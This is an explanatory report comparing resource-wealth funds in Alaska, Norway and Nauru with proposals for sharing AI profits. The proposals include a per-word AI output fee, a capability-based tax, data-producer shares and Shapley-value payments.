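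They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent. They argue that some people worked less, but that Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. In support of this, employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell mainly outside Alaska.

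The study's main weakness is its short baseline. Suitable data begin in 1977, leaving only five years to match Alaska with other states, and those years include the end of a pipeline-building boom that no other state had. The dividend is also small compared with a wage and arrives once a year. The results are good evidence that a payment of one or two thousand dollars does not lead many people to stop working, but they cannot show what would happen if the payment were large enough to live on.

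The evidence on poverty comes mainly from Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage. Official surveys miss much of the dividend income, especially children's, so Berman and Random Reamey estimated what households received and recalculated their incomes without the dividend. In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), they found that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line. Berman's 2018 study of Indigenous Alaskans in rural areas, where jobs are scarce and prices high, put their poverty rate at 22 percent with the dividend and 28 percent without it.

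These calculations assume that nobody would have earned more without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu's result makes that assumption reasonable, though not certain. In 2017, however, Kate Kozminski and Jungho Baek compared yearly dividends with a measure of income inequality and concluded that the dividend had increased inequality. One possible reason is that richer families can invest the money while poorer ones have to spend it. But Kozminski and Baek had to separate the dividend's effect from everything else that was changing in a small oil economy, using only a few decades of annual figures, so their finding deserves less weight than Berman's household-level estimates.

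The dividend's effect on poverty also depends on its size. A family of four received about $13,100 in 2022 and $4,800 in 2026. The federal poverty line for a family that size in Alaska is a little over $40,000.

### How Norway collects its share

Norway claimed the minerals under its part of the North Sea in 1963 and set up a licensing system for companies by royal decree in 1965 (United Nations, 1965), before anyone had found oil there. The first big discovery, the Ekofisk field, came in 1969. The present law, the *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities*, gives the state ownership of all petroleum under the seabed and requires it to manage the resource for the benefit of society as a whole.

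Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* describes three main ways the Norwegian state takes its share. The largest is tax. An oil company that makes a profit of 100 kroner pays the ordinary company tax of 22 percent, then a special tax of 71.8 percent on the remaining 78 kroner, which comes to 56. The state receives 78 kroner in total and the company keeps 22.

Companies accept such a high rate because it applies only to profit, and they can deduct what they spend on building platforms and drilling wells. The state therefore bears most of the cost when a project fails. In principle, a field that is worth developing without the tax is still worth developing with it, so the tax falls mainly on economic rent. But a profit tax gives companies a reason to sell oil cheaply to their own foreign subsidiaries and report the profit abroad. Norway guards against this by having a public board set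 the crude oil price used to calculate the tax.

The second source is direct ownership. Since 1985 the state has held stakes in many oil and gas fields, paying a share of each field's costs and receiving the same share of its income. Petoro, the state company that manages these stakes, puts them at about 30 percent of the country's reserves. They were worth 1.41 trillion kroner, or $150 billion, in August 2026, according to OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* (2026). The third source is dividends from Equinor, a publicly traded oil company in which the state owns 67 percent of the shares.

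An official estimate for 2025 put the Norwegian state's total petroleum income at 656 billion kroner, made up of 373 billion from taxes, 239 billion from direct stakes, 35 billion from Equinor and 9 billion from fees and environmental taxes. More than two-fifths of the total came from ownership. Norway both taxes companies and owns part of the business, which meant taking on some of the risk.

### The 3 percent rule

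Alaska's constitution requires the state to save a quarter of its royalties. Norway's Government Pension Fund Act requires the state to put its entire net cash flow from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. Parliament alone then decides how much to withdraw.

Norway's government draws up a budget that would run a large deficit without oil money, and parliament fills the gap from the fund. A 2001 guideline limits these transfers, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, the government first put this estimate at 4 percent of the fund's value a year and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule* (2025) attributes the change to falling global interest rates, which had lowered expected returns.

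If the estimate is right, the country can spend the fund's income forever without reducing the fund's real value. The phrase "over time" lets governments spend more in a recession, though they should spend less in a boom. They also spread the effect of a sudden rise or fall in the markets over several years.

Norway's government has proposed using 608.4 billion kroner from its oil fund in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports that the fund held 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) at the end of September 2026, so the proposal amounts to 2.8 percent of the fund. The proposed spending is about $11,500 per Norwegian, nearly ten times what an Alaskan received in 2026, although Norwegians get it as hospitals, schools and pensions.

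The rule is not in Norway's constitution, and a parliamentary majority could drop it at any time, but governments of both left and right have mostly kept to it. High taxes probably help because they pay for most public services. A Norwegian government therefore doesn't need to draw extra money from the fund to keep schools open, as an Alaskan government without an income tax might.

Norway invests the fund entirely abroad. Spending so much money at home would push up wages and prices and make it harder for other industries to export. Investing abroad also keeps politicians from using the money to rescue companies in their own districts, and it spreads risk, since the fund doesn't lose value just because Norway's economy is doing badly.

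Most of the fund's value now comes from investment returns rather than oil revenue. By the middle of 2026, the state had paid in 6,285 billion kroner since 1996 and withdrawn 687 billion, while the investments had earned 15,210 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). The Norwegian government attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on a standard index chosen by the finance ministry, which leaves little to stock-picking. Running the fund costs about 0.04 percent of its value a year.

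The fund's growth has made the budget more sensitive to the stock market. The IMF put the fund at about 490 percent of mainland GDP, which excludes oil and shipping, in 2024. Three percent of that is nearly 15 percent of mainland GDP. If the fund lost a third of its value and didn't recover, the rule would eventually require the government to cut spending or raise taxes by about 5 percent of mainland GDP.

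### A shareholder in the AI boom

The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so it owns part of most large companies that make money from AI. In mid-2026 it held 1.28 percent of the chip designer Nvidia, worth $62 billion, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). It also held 1.24 percent of Apple ($52 billion), 1.17 percent of Google's owner Alphabet ($50 billion), 1.27 percent of Microsoft ($35 billion), and 1.7 percent of TSMC, which manufactures most of the advanced chips. The first four stakes are worth about $35,000 per Norwegian, though these companies also sell many products that have little to do with AI.

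Shares in chip companies drove the fund's record profit in the first half of 2026. Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026) lists the ten shares that earned the most, and nine are in companies that design chips, make them or build chipmaking machines. Together the ten earned 857 billion kroner, nearly half of the fund's total return. The managers also estimate that the fund would lose between 20 and 37 percent of its value in four kinds of crisis, one of which is an "AI correction".

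Norway bought these shares on the open market. Its gains don't depend on how much Norwegians contributed to the text that language models learn from, and a Kenyan or Bolivian who contributed just as much gets none of the money. A state can therefore share in AI profits without proving any claim to them, if it already has money to invest.

The fund's shares give it votes but little control. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026. The fund may not own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any company, and usually owns much less. At Alphabet, the two founders hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so the fund could not outvote them even if most other investors agreed with it.

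Selling its shares is the fund's stronger threat, and Norway has had rules for doing so since 2004. An independent Council on Ethics looked for companies involved in serious wrongdoing, such as grave human rights abuses, and recommended which ones to exclude, but Norges Bank made the final decision. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories, and the US government objected publicly.

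The Council planned to look next at technology companies that supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) reports that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the fund would have to sell its stakes in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) put the possible sale at up to $230 billion. On 4 November 2025 parliament suspended the rules. The Council could still investigate companies but no longer recommend excluding them, and Norges Bank could no longer exclude any on ethical grounds.

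Stoltenberg argued that selling shares in some of the world's largest companies would undermine a fund meant to own a little of everything, and with it the welfare state. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, concluded that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". Both have a point, since the fund's technology shares had become too valuable for the government to risk an independent body ordering their sale, even though parliament had declared ethics and returns equally important.

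*Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026) summarises new rules that a government-appointed committee proposed in October 2026. Norges Bank would normally try to change a company's behaviour first and exclude it only if that failed. The Council on Ethics would assess the risk of wrongdoing but would no longer recommend what to do about it. The changes would make sudden sales less likely but would also give the choice to the institution whose main job is to earn money.

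### How Nauru lost its phosphate money

Nauru, the Pacific island that later sponsored The Metals Company's seabed contract, also owned a resource that could not move. Phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser, covered its interior. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had mined it for decades and paid the islanders very little. After independence in 1968, Nauru bought the mines and began saving part of the income in the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust for when the phosphate ran out.

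By 1991 the trust was worth an estimated A$1.3 billion, or well over A$100,000 for each of the island's roughly 10,000 people. By 2002 about A$138 million was left. The trust had bought hotels and office towers, several of which lost money, and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. Advisers and swindlers took some of the money. The government also ran large deficits and borrowed against the trust's property to cover them. When it stopped repaying the loans, creditors seized the buildings, including the 52-storey Nauru House in Melbourne in 2004.

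Nauru's losses came partly from bad investments, which every large fund makes, but also from weak controls. The government had no effective limit on what it could spend or borrow against the trust, and the public had no reliable accounts to show the money disappearing. Norway's fund publishes every investment and shareholder vote, and it owns shares in thousands of companies so that no single mistake matters much. Alaska's government can waste its fund's earnings, but it can't spend the principal unless voters agree to change the constitution.

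Nauru's small population made its task harder. The same families governed the country, owned the land and received the royalties, and there was little other industry to tax once the phosphate declined. Nauru set up a new trust fund in 2015. Australia and other donors help fund and oversee it, and its rules bar the government from withdrawing money during a long build-up period.

### Control before the money arrived

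Alaska had its mineral rights nine years before oil was found at Prudhoe Bay, and Norway claimed its seabed six years before oil was found at Ekofisk, so neither had to take a profitable field from a private owner. Companies came knowing that the state owned the oil. Governments could still raise their share later, as Norway did with its special tax in 1975, because companies couldn't take the oil with them if they left.

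The rules for saving came much later. Norway produced oil for 25 years before it made its first deposit in 1996, and spent the early income on public services, industry and paying off debt. Alaska had already spent the $900 million from its 1969 auction when voters approved the amendment. Both were able to start saving late because they kept control of the oil still in the ground. A government that copied these funds for AI would start from a weaker position, since private companies already own the leading models and can move much of their business abroad.

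## The AI Dividend: a fee on AI output paid equally to residents

The AI Dividend, a 2023 proposal for the United States, would put a fee on every word that AI generates and divide the money equally among residents. A government can charge for what companies' AI models produce within its borders without owning any models itself. Data dividends had entered American politics a few years earlier, when the companies they targeted mostly sold advertising.

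Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for a data dividend in his State of the State speech in February 2019, saying consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He meant personal data, such as what people search for and buy. KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* noted that he gave no hint whether he wanted a tax, a refund to customers or something else.

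By May, Newsom had assigned a team to develop the idea, but its form was still under debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (2019). The possibilities included an Alaska-style fund, direct payments to people who let companies sell their data, and a state tax paid out to consumers. Only the companies had estimates of what the data were worth. Olaf Groth, who runs a technology advisory firm, expected a small percentage of revenue, split among so many customers, to be "too tiny to matter much".

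A group of researchers responded to Newsom with the *Data Dividends Working Paper*, which proposed taxing companies according to how much their business depended on storing user data. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank that promoted the plan, described it as a charge per user, with a threshold to exempt firms that relied less on this data. The money would pay for education, broadband and other public goods. The researchers thought the dividend should be collective because one person's data is useful only in combination with other people's. California has not adopted this or any other data dividend.

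### How the AI Dividend would work

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, moved the argument from personal data to public writing and pictures. In June 2023 the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier published their plan in Politico. The essay is also on Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, as *The AI Dividend* (2023), and a longer policy text gives the details.

A company would pay $0.001 for each word its AI generates, with similar fees for images and other output. It would owe the fee even if it gave the service away, and would still owe it on the model's output after selling the model to another business. A product would be exempt only if its training data were entirely private and the creators expressly agreed to AI use when they created the data, conditions no general-purpose chatbot could meet.

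In return, companies would get a compulsory licence, which lets someone use a work at a set price without asking the owner, as American musicians can when they record cover versions of songs. The licence would cover training on public data, but the essay says it would not override normal copyright law, so its value is unclear. If courts decide that training is fair use, companies don't need a licence, and if they decide otherwise, a licence that leaves copyright intact doesn't protect them.

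*The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) sets the threshold for paying the fee at $10 million of annual revenue. It says that only "Big Tech" would pay, but many fairly small software companies exceed that threshold. Foreign organisations would pay whatever their size, so that American companies could not avoid the fee through a shell company abroad.

The Commerce Department would collect the fees every month and pay them out every quarter, keeping no more than 1 percent for administration. In the essay, every resident receives an equal share, while in the policy text every adult does. The first payment would be a paper cheque, so that people notice it. Raghavan and Schneier compare the plan to Alaska's dividend, but their fund would save nothing, so the payments would last only as long as the fees came in.

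### What a tenth of a cent per word adds up to

By the essay's estimate, the fees would pay each person "a couple hundred dollars" a year. Paying $200 to each of about 340 million residents would cost $68 billion, which is the fee on 68 trillion words. If only adults qualified, the fee on about 54 trillion words would be enough.

AI companies can easily produce that many words. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is about 36.5 trillion a year from one company, though its customers are all over the world.

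The problem is that the fee far exceeds what developers now pay for the text itself, according to the price lists in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud. At three-quarters of a word per token, a million tokens make 750,000 words, and the fee on them is $750.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Price with the fee added | Fee as a multiple of the price |
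|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $790 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $15 | $765 | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $760 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, at a discounted rate | $0.25 | $750.25 | 3,000 |

The fee was just as far out of proportion to the price of using AI models in 2023. A reader of Schneier's blog worked out within hours that it would make one of OpenAI's cheaper models about 350 times as expensive to use.

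Raghavan and Schneier anticipated part of this. They argue that a fee of even 100 times the cost of generating the text would leave most uses affordable, because human writing costs so much more than machine writing. That is true of a 500-word business letter, for which the fee would be 50 cents. But a company with a free chatbot would owe about $1,100 a year in fees for each user who gets ten 300-word answers a day. Few companies would keep offering a free service on those terms.

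The fee would raise costs even more for software that works on long tasks by itself. Current models generate a lot of reasoning that the customer may never read, and Google Cloud bills it as output. Under the policy text, the fee applies where "words, pixels, or other tokens are first produced", which seems to include hidden reasoning. A programming job that used 10 million tokens would cost $400 at the top price in the table and $7,900 with the fee. Exempting the reasoning would solve that problem but give up much of the revenue.

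Estimating what the proposed fee would raise helps show how much lower the rate should be. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts world demand in 2026 at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The lower figure is about 6.3 quadrillion tokens a year. If Americans account for a quarter of that and kept using AI just as much, the fee would raise $1.2 trillion a year, or about $3,500 per resident. But the fee would lead them to use AI less, and most of that money would never be collected.

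Raising only $68 billion from the same tokens would take a fee of about $43 per million, which would still double the price of the best models. At the upper token estimate, $2.20 per million would be enough. So a fee that paid $200 per person would be between a seventeenth and a 350th of the proposed fee, and higher if people used AI less. Better data would narrow the range only a little. Google's models processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, but that total includes input as well as output. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* similarly objected that an earlier total mostly measured computing effort.

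Any fixed fee per word would also go out of date quickly, because demand is growing about tenfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. A percentage of sales would adjust automatically. It would also take the same share of every model's price, whereas the per-word fee would be 3,000 times the price of one model and 19 times the price of another. But the payments could be tiny, as Groth worried. To pay everyone $200, a 10 percent charge would require $680 billion of American AI sales, roughly equal to Walmart's worldwide sales. With $100 billion of sales, it would pay each person $29.

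### Who would bear the fee

Opponents of Newsom's plan predicted that consumers would pay for their own dividend (National Taxpayers Union, *Data dividend proposals would leave consumers as the ones who pay*). The Pacific Research Institute's *California “Data Dividend” Plan Would Hurt Consumers, Increase Government Power* concluded that citizens would be no better off and would face higher prices.

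They are largely right about the total if the fee is charged per word. A $200 annual dividend requires 200,000 charged words per resident, or about 550 a day, including those that businesses generate. If companies pass on the whole fee, the average resident pays $200, directly or through the price of other goods, and gets $200 back.

But few people use an average amount of AI. Someone who never uses a chatbot would come out ahead, while a freelance programmer whose tools generate five million words a year would face $5,000 in fees. Heavy users probably earn more than most people, so the scheme might well reduce inequality. But it would do so by moving money from heavy users to light users, even though the argument for a dividend was that AI companies owe the public something.

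Even a very profitable company would raise its prices, because the fee makes each additional word more expensive to supply. A tax on economic rent, such as Norway's tax on oil, avoids this because the price that maximises profit before the tax still maximises it afterwards. Shareholders therefore bear most of the cost. This is a strong reason to charge AI companies on their rent rather than their output, if that rent can be measured.

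### Why everyone would get the same amount

Under the AI Dividend, prolific writers get the same payment as people who have never posted anything. Raghavan and Schneier defend this on practical grounds, arguing that nobody can tell whose writing contributed to a given answer, and that paying by the word would encourage people to fill the web with worthless text, whether they wrote it themselves or had an AI generate it.

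An experiment suggests a further reason. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated paying people according to how much their data improved a model. They used ten public datasets, including credit applications, medical records, product reviews and pictures of clothes, with between 242 and about 420,000 training examples each. They trained simple models on these datasets to sort examples into categories, such as people with and without heart disease.

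For each example, they estimated how much worse the model would perform without it. Retraining the model once for every example would have taken far too long, so they used a mathematical shortcut called an influence function. They checked the estimates by removing a sample of the examples and measuring the real effects. The two matched closely for the simplest type of model (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly for a neural network (0.24), the type most like today's AI.

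Some examples make a model worse, but contributors can't be paid negative amounts. Vincent and colleagues therefore tried four rules for turning the estimates into payments. The third column below uses an invented dataset of three examples, one that does 100 points of harm and two that help by 1 and 2 points. The last column uses the real data and shows the typical payment in the lower-paid of two demographic groups as a percentage of that in the higher-paid group.

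| Rule | How it works | Shares for effects of −100, +1 and +2 | Lower-paid group's median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Raise every score by the same amount, so that the worst example gets nothing | 0%, 49.8%, 50.2% | 100% |
| Binning | Pay examples at or above the median twice as much as the rest | 20%, 40%, 40% | 70% |
| Absolute value | Count harm as if it were help, since bad examples can reveal faults, then shift | 99%, 0%, 1% | 56% |
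| Clipping | Pay nothing for harmful examples and pay the others in proportion | 0%, 33%, 67% | 24% |

The rules produced very different payments from the same estimates. Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. US income scored 39. Where each person had supplied one example, the shift rule gave almost equal payments, while absolute value and clipping sometimes scored around 80. In a dataset about people's incomes, a few contributors earned 25 to 50 times the average payment, and under the absolute value rule the typical man received 2.5 times as much as the typical woman. Nobody in the dataset had done anything to deserve more or less than anyone else, because each person's "contribution" was a record of details such as their age and job.

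In the two sets of reviews, payments were very unequal even under the shift rule, because a few people had written a large share of the reviews. Adding up each reviewer's effects first and then shifting the totals brought the Gini index below 2. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic, since one reviewer with a very bad total sets the zero point so far below everyone else that the differences among the rest hardly affect the payments.

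The simulation shows that someone still has to choose a formula for turning measured contributions into payments, and that this choice can matter more than the measurements. It used small models doing simple tasks, so it doesn't show what a language model's contributors would receive. Vincent and colleagues also point out that even very unequal dividends could reduce inequality if the largest payments went to poor people.

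Equal payment is also a choice of this kind. Vincent and Hecht (2023) observe in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* that if California paid only its own residents, it would in effect value each resident's data at 1 and everyone else's at 0. Paying nobody values all past contributions at 0. They also cite the Electronic Frontier Foundation's concern that badly designed payments could push poor people into giving up more of their privacy than is good for them. An equal dividend gives nobody a reason to give up more privacy. But prolific contributors have grounds to complain, since the reviewers who wrote hundreds of reviews supplied more than the others.

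### A tax that companies can argue down

In June 2026 Vincent proposed a different charge in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*. He co-wrote the 2021 plan for a tax per user, but he now thinks a system's abilities are a better sign of how much it depends on other people's data. Because every known way of building powerful AI needs huge amounts of data, the government would presume that part of the economic rent a company earns from a very capable system came from the knowledge commons. It would tax that part unless the company proved otherwise.

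Vincent's example is a system that earns $10 billion a year in rent. He sets the presumed share at 50 percent, a placeholder from Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership, so the company's taxable base would start at $5 billion. If the company showed that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly fair sources, the base would fall to $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of, say, 40 percent, it would owe $1 billion instead of $2 billion.

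The company would have to do five things to get the reduction:

1. List the datasets that went into the model.
2. State how it obtained each one, for example by buying a licence or producing the data itself.
3. Supply documents that prove this.
4. Show how heavily it used each dataset in training.
5. Report experiments, such as training on different mixtures of data, that show which datasets produced the abilities in question.

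Independent auditors would review the evidence, tax authorities would set the rules, and courts would settle disputes. Companies would have to explain more about more capable systems. They could also earn credits by supporting a commons directly, such as by contributing data or releasing a model.

This design is attractive because it makes the party with the information produce it. Companies gain nothing by telling the Cali Fund which genetic sequences they use, but under Vincent's tax, withholding information would cost a company money. Economists say taxes on computing or automation could slow investment, a problem Vincent also hopes to avoid. He describes his tax as one on unexplained capability that a company can avoid entirely by accounting for its data.

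But capability is only a rough measure of what a company took from the commons. If two companies trained on the same text, the one with more chips would probably get the better model, so it would face a higher presumed rate without having used more text. Vincent accepts that abilities have many sources and that the presumption might fail one day. He also warns that the scheme would collapse if companies captured the auditors.

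The $10 billion may be harder to establish than the 50 percent. Even when a company reports a profit, calculating how much of it is rent requires deciding what return its investors needed. Norway can do something like this for oil partly because crude has a market price, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for the rent in a chatbot subscription.

The large reduction for licensed data is also questionable. A company could pay a website's owner for posts that users wrote for free, and the users might never see the money. Vincent wants reductions only for data from fair markets, so auditors would have to judge whether each deal was fair. Even a properly licensed physics textbook contains inherited knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics. Paying the publisher settles the living author's claim but not the public's claim to that knowledge, and the public's claim is the better argument for paying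 everyone.

### Whether the charges favour large companies

Both proposals try to spare small companies. The AI Dividend does it badly, because a company that passes $10 million in revenue would owe the fee on all its output. A company charging $40 per million tokens would earn $10 million by selling 250 billion tokens, and would owe $187.5 million in fees on them. Charging only for words above a yearly allowance would prevent this jump. The rule for foreign companies is harder to defend, since a two-person firm in Toronto would pay from its first word while an American competitor with $9 million in revenue paid nothing.

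Neither rule deals with models that people download and run on their own computers. The developer would owe the fee but would have no way to count the words, and a developer abroad could ignore the bill. The fee would push users towards downloadable models, including those made by very large companies.

Vincent's tax has a different bias, in favour of big developers, which can afford lawyers, licences and expensive experiments with different mixtures of training data. Vincent suggests special treatment for small, open and non-profit projects. A young company would often not need it, because it has no rent to tax. It would be at a disadvantage later, once it was profitable and competing with a rival that had bought exclusive rights to valuable archives. The rival would already have better data, and would also lose less of its profit to the tax.

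## Paying the people whose work trained the model

The AI Dividend would pay every resident the same amount. An internal Anthropic memo from the summer of 2021, a few months after the company's founding, instead proposed that the people whose data trained a model own part of it, in proportion to their contribution. The memo, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that authors brought over pirated books.

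### Anthropic's 2021 memo

RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of shared ownership, describes a memo in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). According to the memo, a few large companies train AI on the labour of many scattered people, keep the profits, and in the long run make that labour obsolete. If nothing changed, AI companies would grow more unpopular but keep taking the data. Creators would try to block access to their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general.

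The proposed remedy was to treat each trained model as a kind of company in which contributors hold shares. They would receive a fraction of the model's profits, as "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, then as a norm, and eventually contributors would have a legal right to them. Shares are attractive because a legislature can easily cut a cash payment, as Alaska's has, but would find it harder to take property from its owners.

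RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) attributed the memo to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the group's later essay says the author is unknown. Margin notes show that Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones took the idea seriously. Jones compared the economics to farming and forestry, where many small suppliers provide something essential and market rules keep any one buyer from taking all the value. Amodei thought the industry might eventually reach such a bargain, but only after "hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and hoped to skip that stage.

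No AI company has adopted the plan or publicly proposed it. RadicalxChange blames competition, because a company that gave away part of its profits would be at a disadvantage against rivals that trained on the same text for free. That is probably the main reason, but the plan also has flaws. Developers replace their models every few months, so shares in one model would soon be worthless unless they carried over to its successors. A developer can also spend its income on the next model and report no profit for years. Companies also rarely pay for material they can take without paying. In June 2021, around the time the memo circulated, Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

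### Measuring contributions with the Shapley value

Paying people in proportion to their contributions requires measuring each contribution. The standard method is the Shapley value from game theory. If v(S) is the value of a model trained on the data of a group S, a contributor who joins that group adds v(S plus the newcomer) − v(S). The contributor's Shapley value is the average of this difference over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

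*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that make this rule attractive, and no other rule has all four. The shares add up to exactly what the data is worth. Contributors who always add the same amount get the same share. A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. If a model earns money in two ways, a contributor's total share is the sum of their shares of each.

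Suppose a model is trained on a newspaper, a programming forum, and a website that republishes the newspaper's articles. With the newspaper alone, the model would earn $60 million, and with the copies alone it would earn the same. With the forum alone, it would earn $28 million. With the newspaper and the forum together, it would earn $100 million, because each makes the other more useful. Adding the copies would not change that total. The table shows what each contributor adds, in millions of dollars.

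| Order of joining | Newspaper | Copying site | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, copying site, forum | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Newspaper, forum, copying site | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Copying site, newspaper, forum | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Copying site, forum, newspaper | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Forum, newspaper, copying site | 72 | 0 | 28 |
| Forum, copying site, newspaper | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 32 | 32 | 36 |

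The copying site earns as much as the newspaper. Without the copying site, the newspaper would get $66 million and the forum $34 million. With nine copying sites, the newspaper would get about $6 million and the copiers would get $55 million between them. Such a payment scheme would reward people for copying other people's work.

Zheng and colleagues found the same distortion in experiments. They propose valuing the original sources first, then valuing derived material only for what it adds to them. In the example, this restores the newspaper's $66 million and leaves the copier with nothing. But it requires knowing which text is the original, and records of where data came from are poor. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70 percent of which had gaps in their licence information.

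Developers have their own reasons to remove duplicates. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* in the Bartz case, Anthropic noticed early on that training on several copies of a book made a model memorise it. But removing duplicates doesn't settle who should be paid, because the developer may keep the copier's version and discard the original.

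Exact Shapley values are also too expensive to calculate. Three contributors can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and the calculation requires a model for each. Twenty contributors can form about a million groups. The computing for the larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, so a million such models would cost nearly $3 trillion. Three hundred contributors can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a large model learns from many millions of people. Researchers can test a sample of the groups or use small models in place of large ones, but this gives only estimates. Vincent and colleagues tried a shortcut called influence functions, but the results matched the real effects poorly for a neural network.

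### A shortcut from the developer's own records

Economist Glen Weyl, who founded RadicalxChange, and computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* that every time companies train a model, they already produce the numbers they need to set those rates. Weyl and Castro Fernandez would use scaling laws to decide how much money should go to data, and the data mixture to divide it.

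A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as the developer adds data and computing power. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, give a common version:

error = E + a·m⁻ᵅ + b·d⁻ᵝ

Here m is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and d is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large both became. Developers estimate the other values from training runs. The formula lets them predict how much better a model would be with more data, or with the same data and a larger model.

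Economists have a standard way to turn such an estimate into a share of income. If 10 percent more data would raise a model's value by 2 percent, data's share is 20 percent, or $200 million for a model worth $1 billion.

The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of data a developer uses in training. Developers choose these proportions carefully because they affect performance, so a large share suggests that a source is valuable. If payments followed the mixture and journalism made up 5 percent of it, publishers would get $10 million of the $200 million, and nobody would have to value individual articles. Researchers at Apple and Sorbonne University showed in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) that a few small training runs can predict the best proportions for a much larger model, so an outside auditor might be able to check a company's figures fairly cheaply.

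The shortcut has weaknesses too. A source's weight partly reflects how much of it exists. Web pages made up three-quarters of Olmo 3's pre-training corpus because of the size of the web rather than the value of each page. Comparing a source's share of the training data with its share of the available text would be more informative. The company also controls the mixture, so if it had to pay by weight, it could replace expensive journalism with text from its own models.

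Scaling laws value data only by its quantity, but quality also matters. Bilmes and colleagues trained image-recognition models on subsets of a well-known picture collection and found that small, well-chosen sets beat large, poor ones at every computing budget they tried. Scaling laws also have diminishing returns, so each additional page is worth less as the total grows. If writers were paid on this basis, data's share of the income could shrink because other people had published more, even though the model would still be useless without any text. Scaling laws predict errors, so someone would still have to estimate how much money a small improvement is worth.

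These problems matter less if the aim is a rough division between groups such as publishers and programmers. The method was never meant to work out what one journalist should get. Precision may also matter little for maintaining the supply of data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) compares equal shares with shares weighted by quality in a mathematical model with a high-quality and a low-quality creator. Weighting by quality moves money from one creator to the other, but both still contribute and the AI platform earns the same, because it keeps a fixed share of the revenue. A greater concern for creators is the paper's warning that payment can increase displacement. Payment probably has this effect because it attracts more human work, which makes the AI a better substitute for the people who supplied it.

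### Court rulings on training

A company has little reason to use any of these formulas if it can legally train for free. American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted work without permission. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

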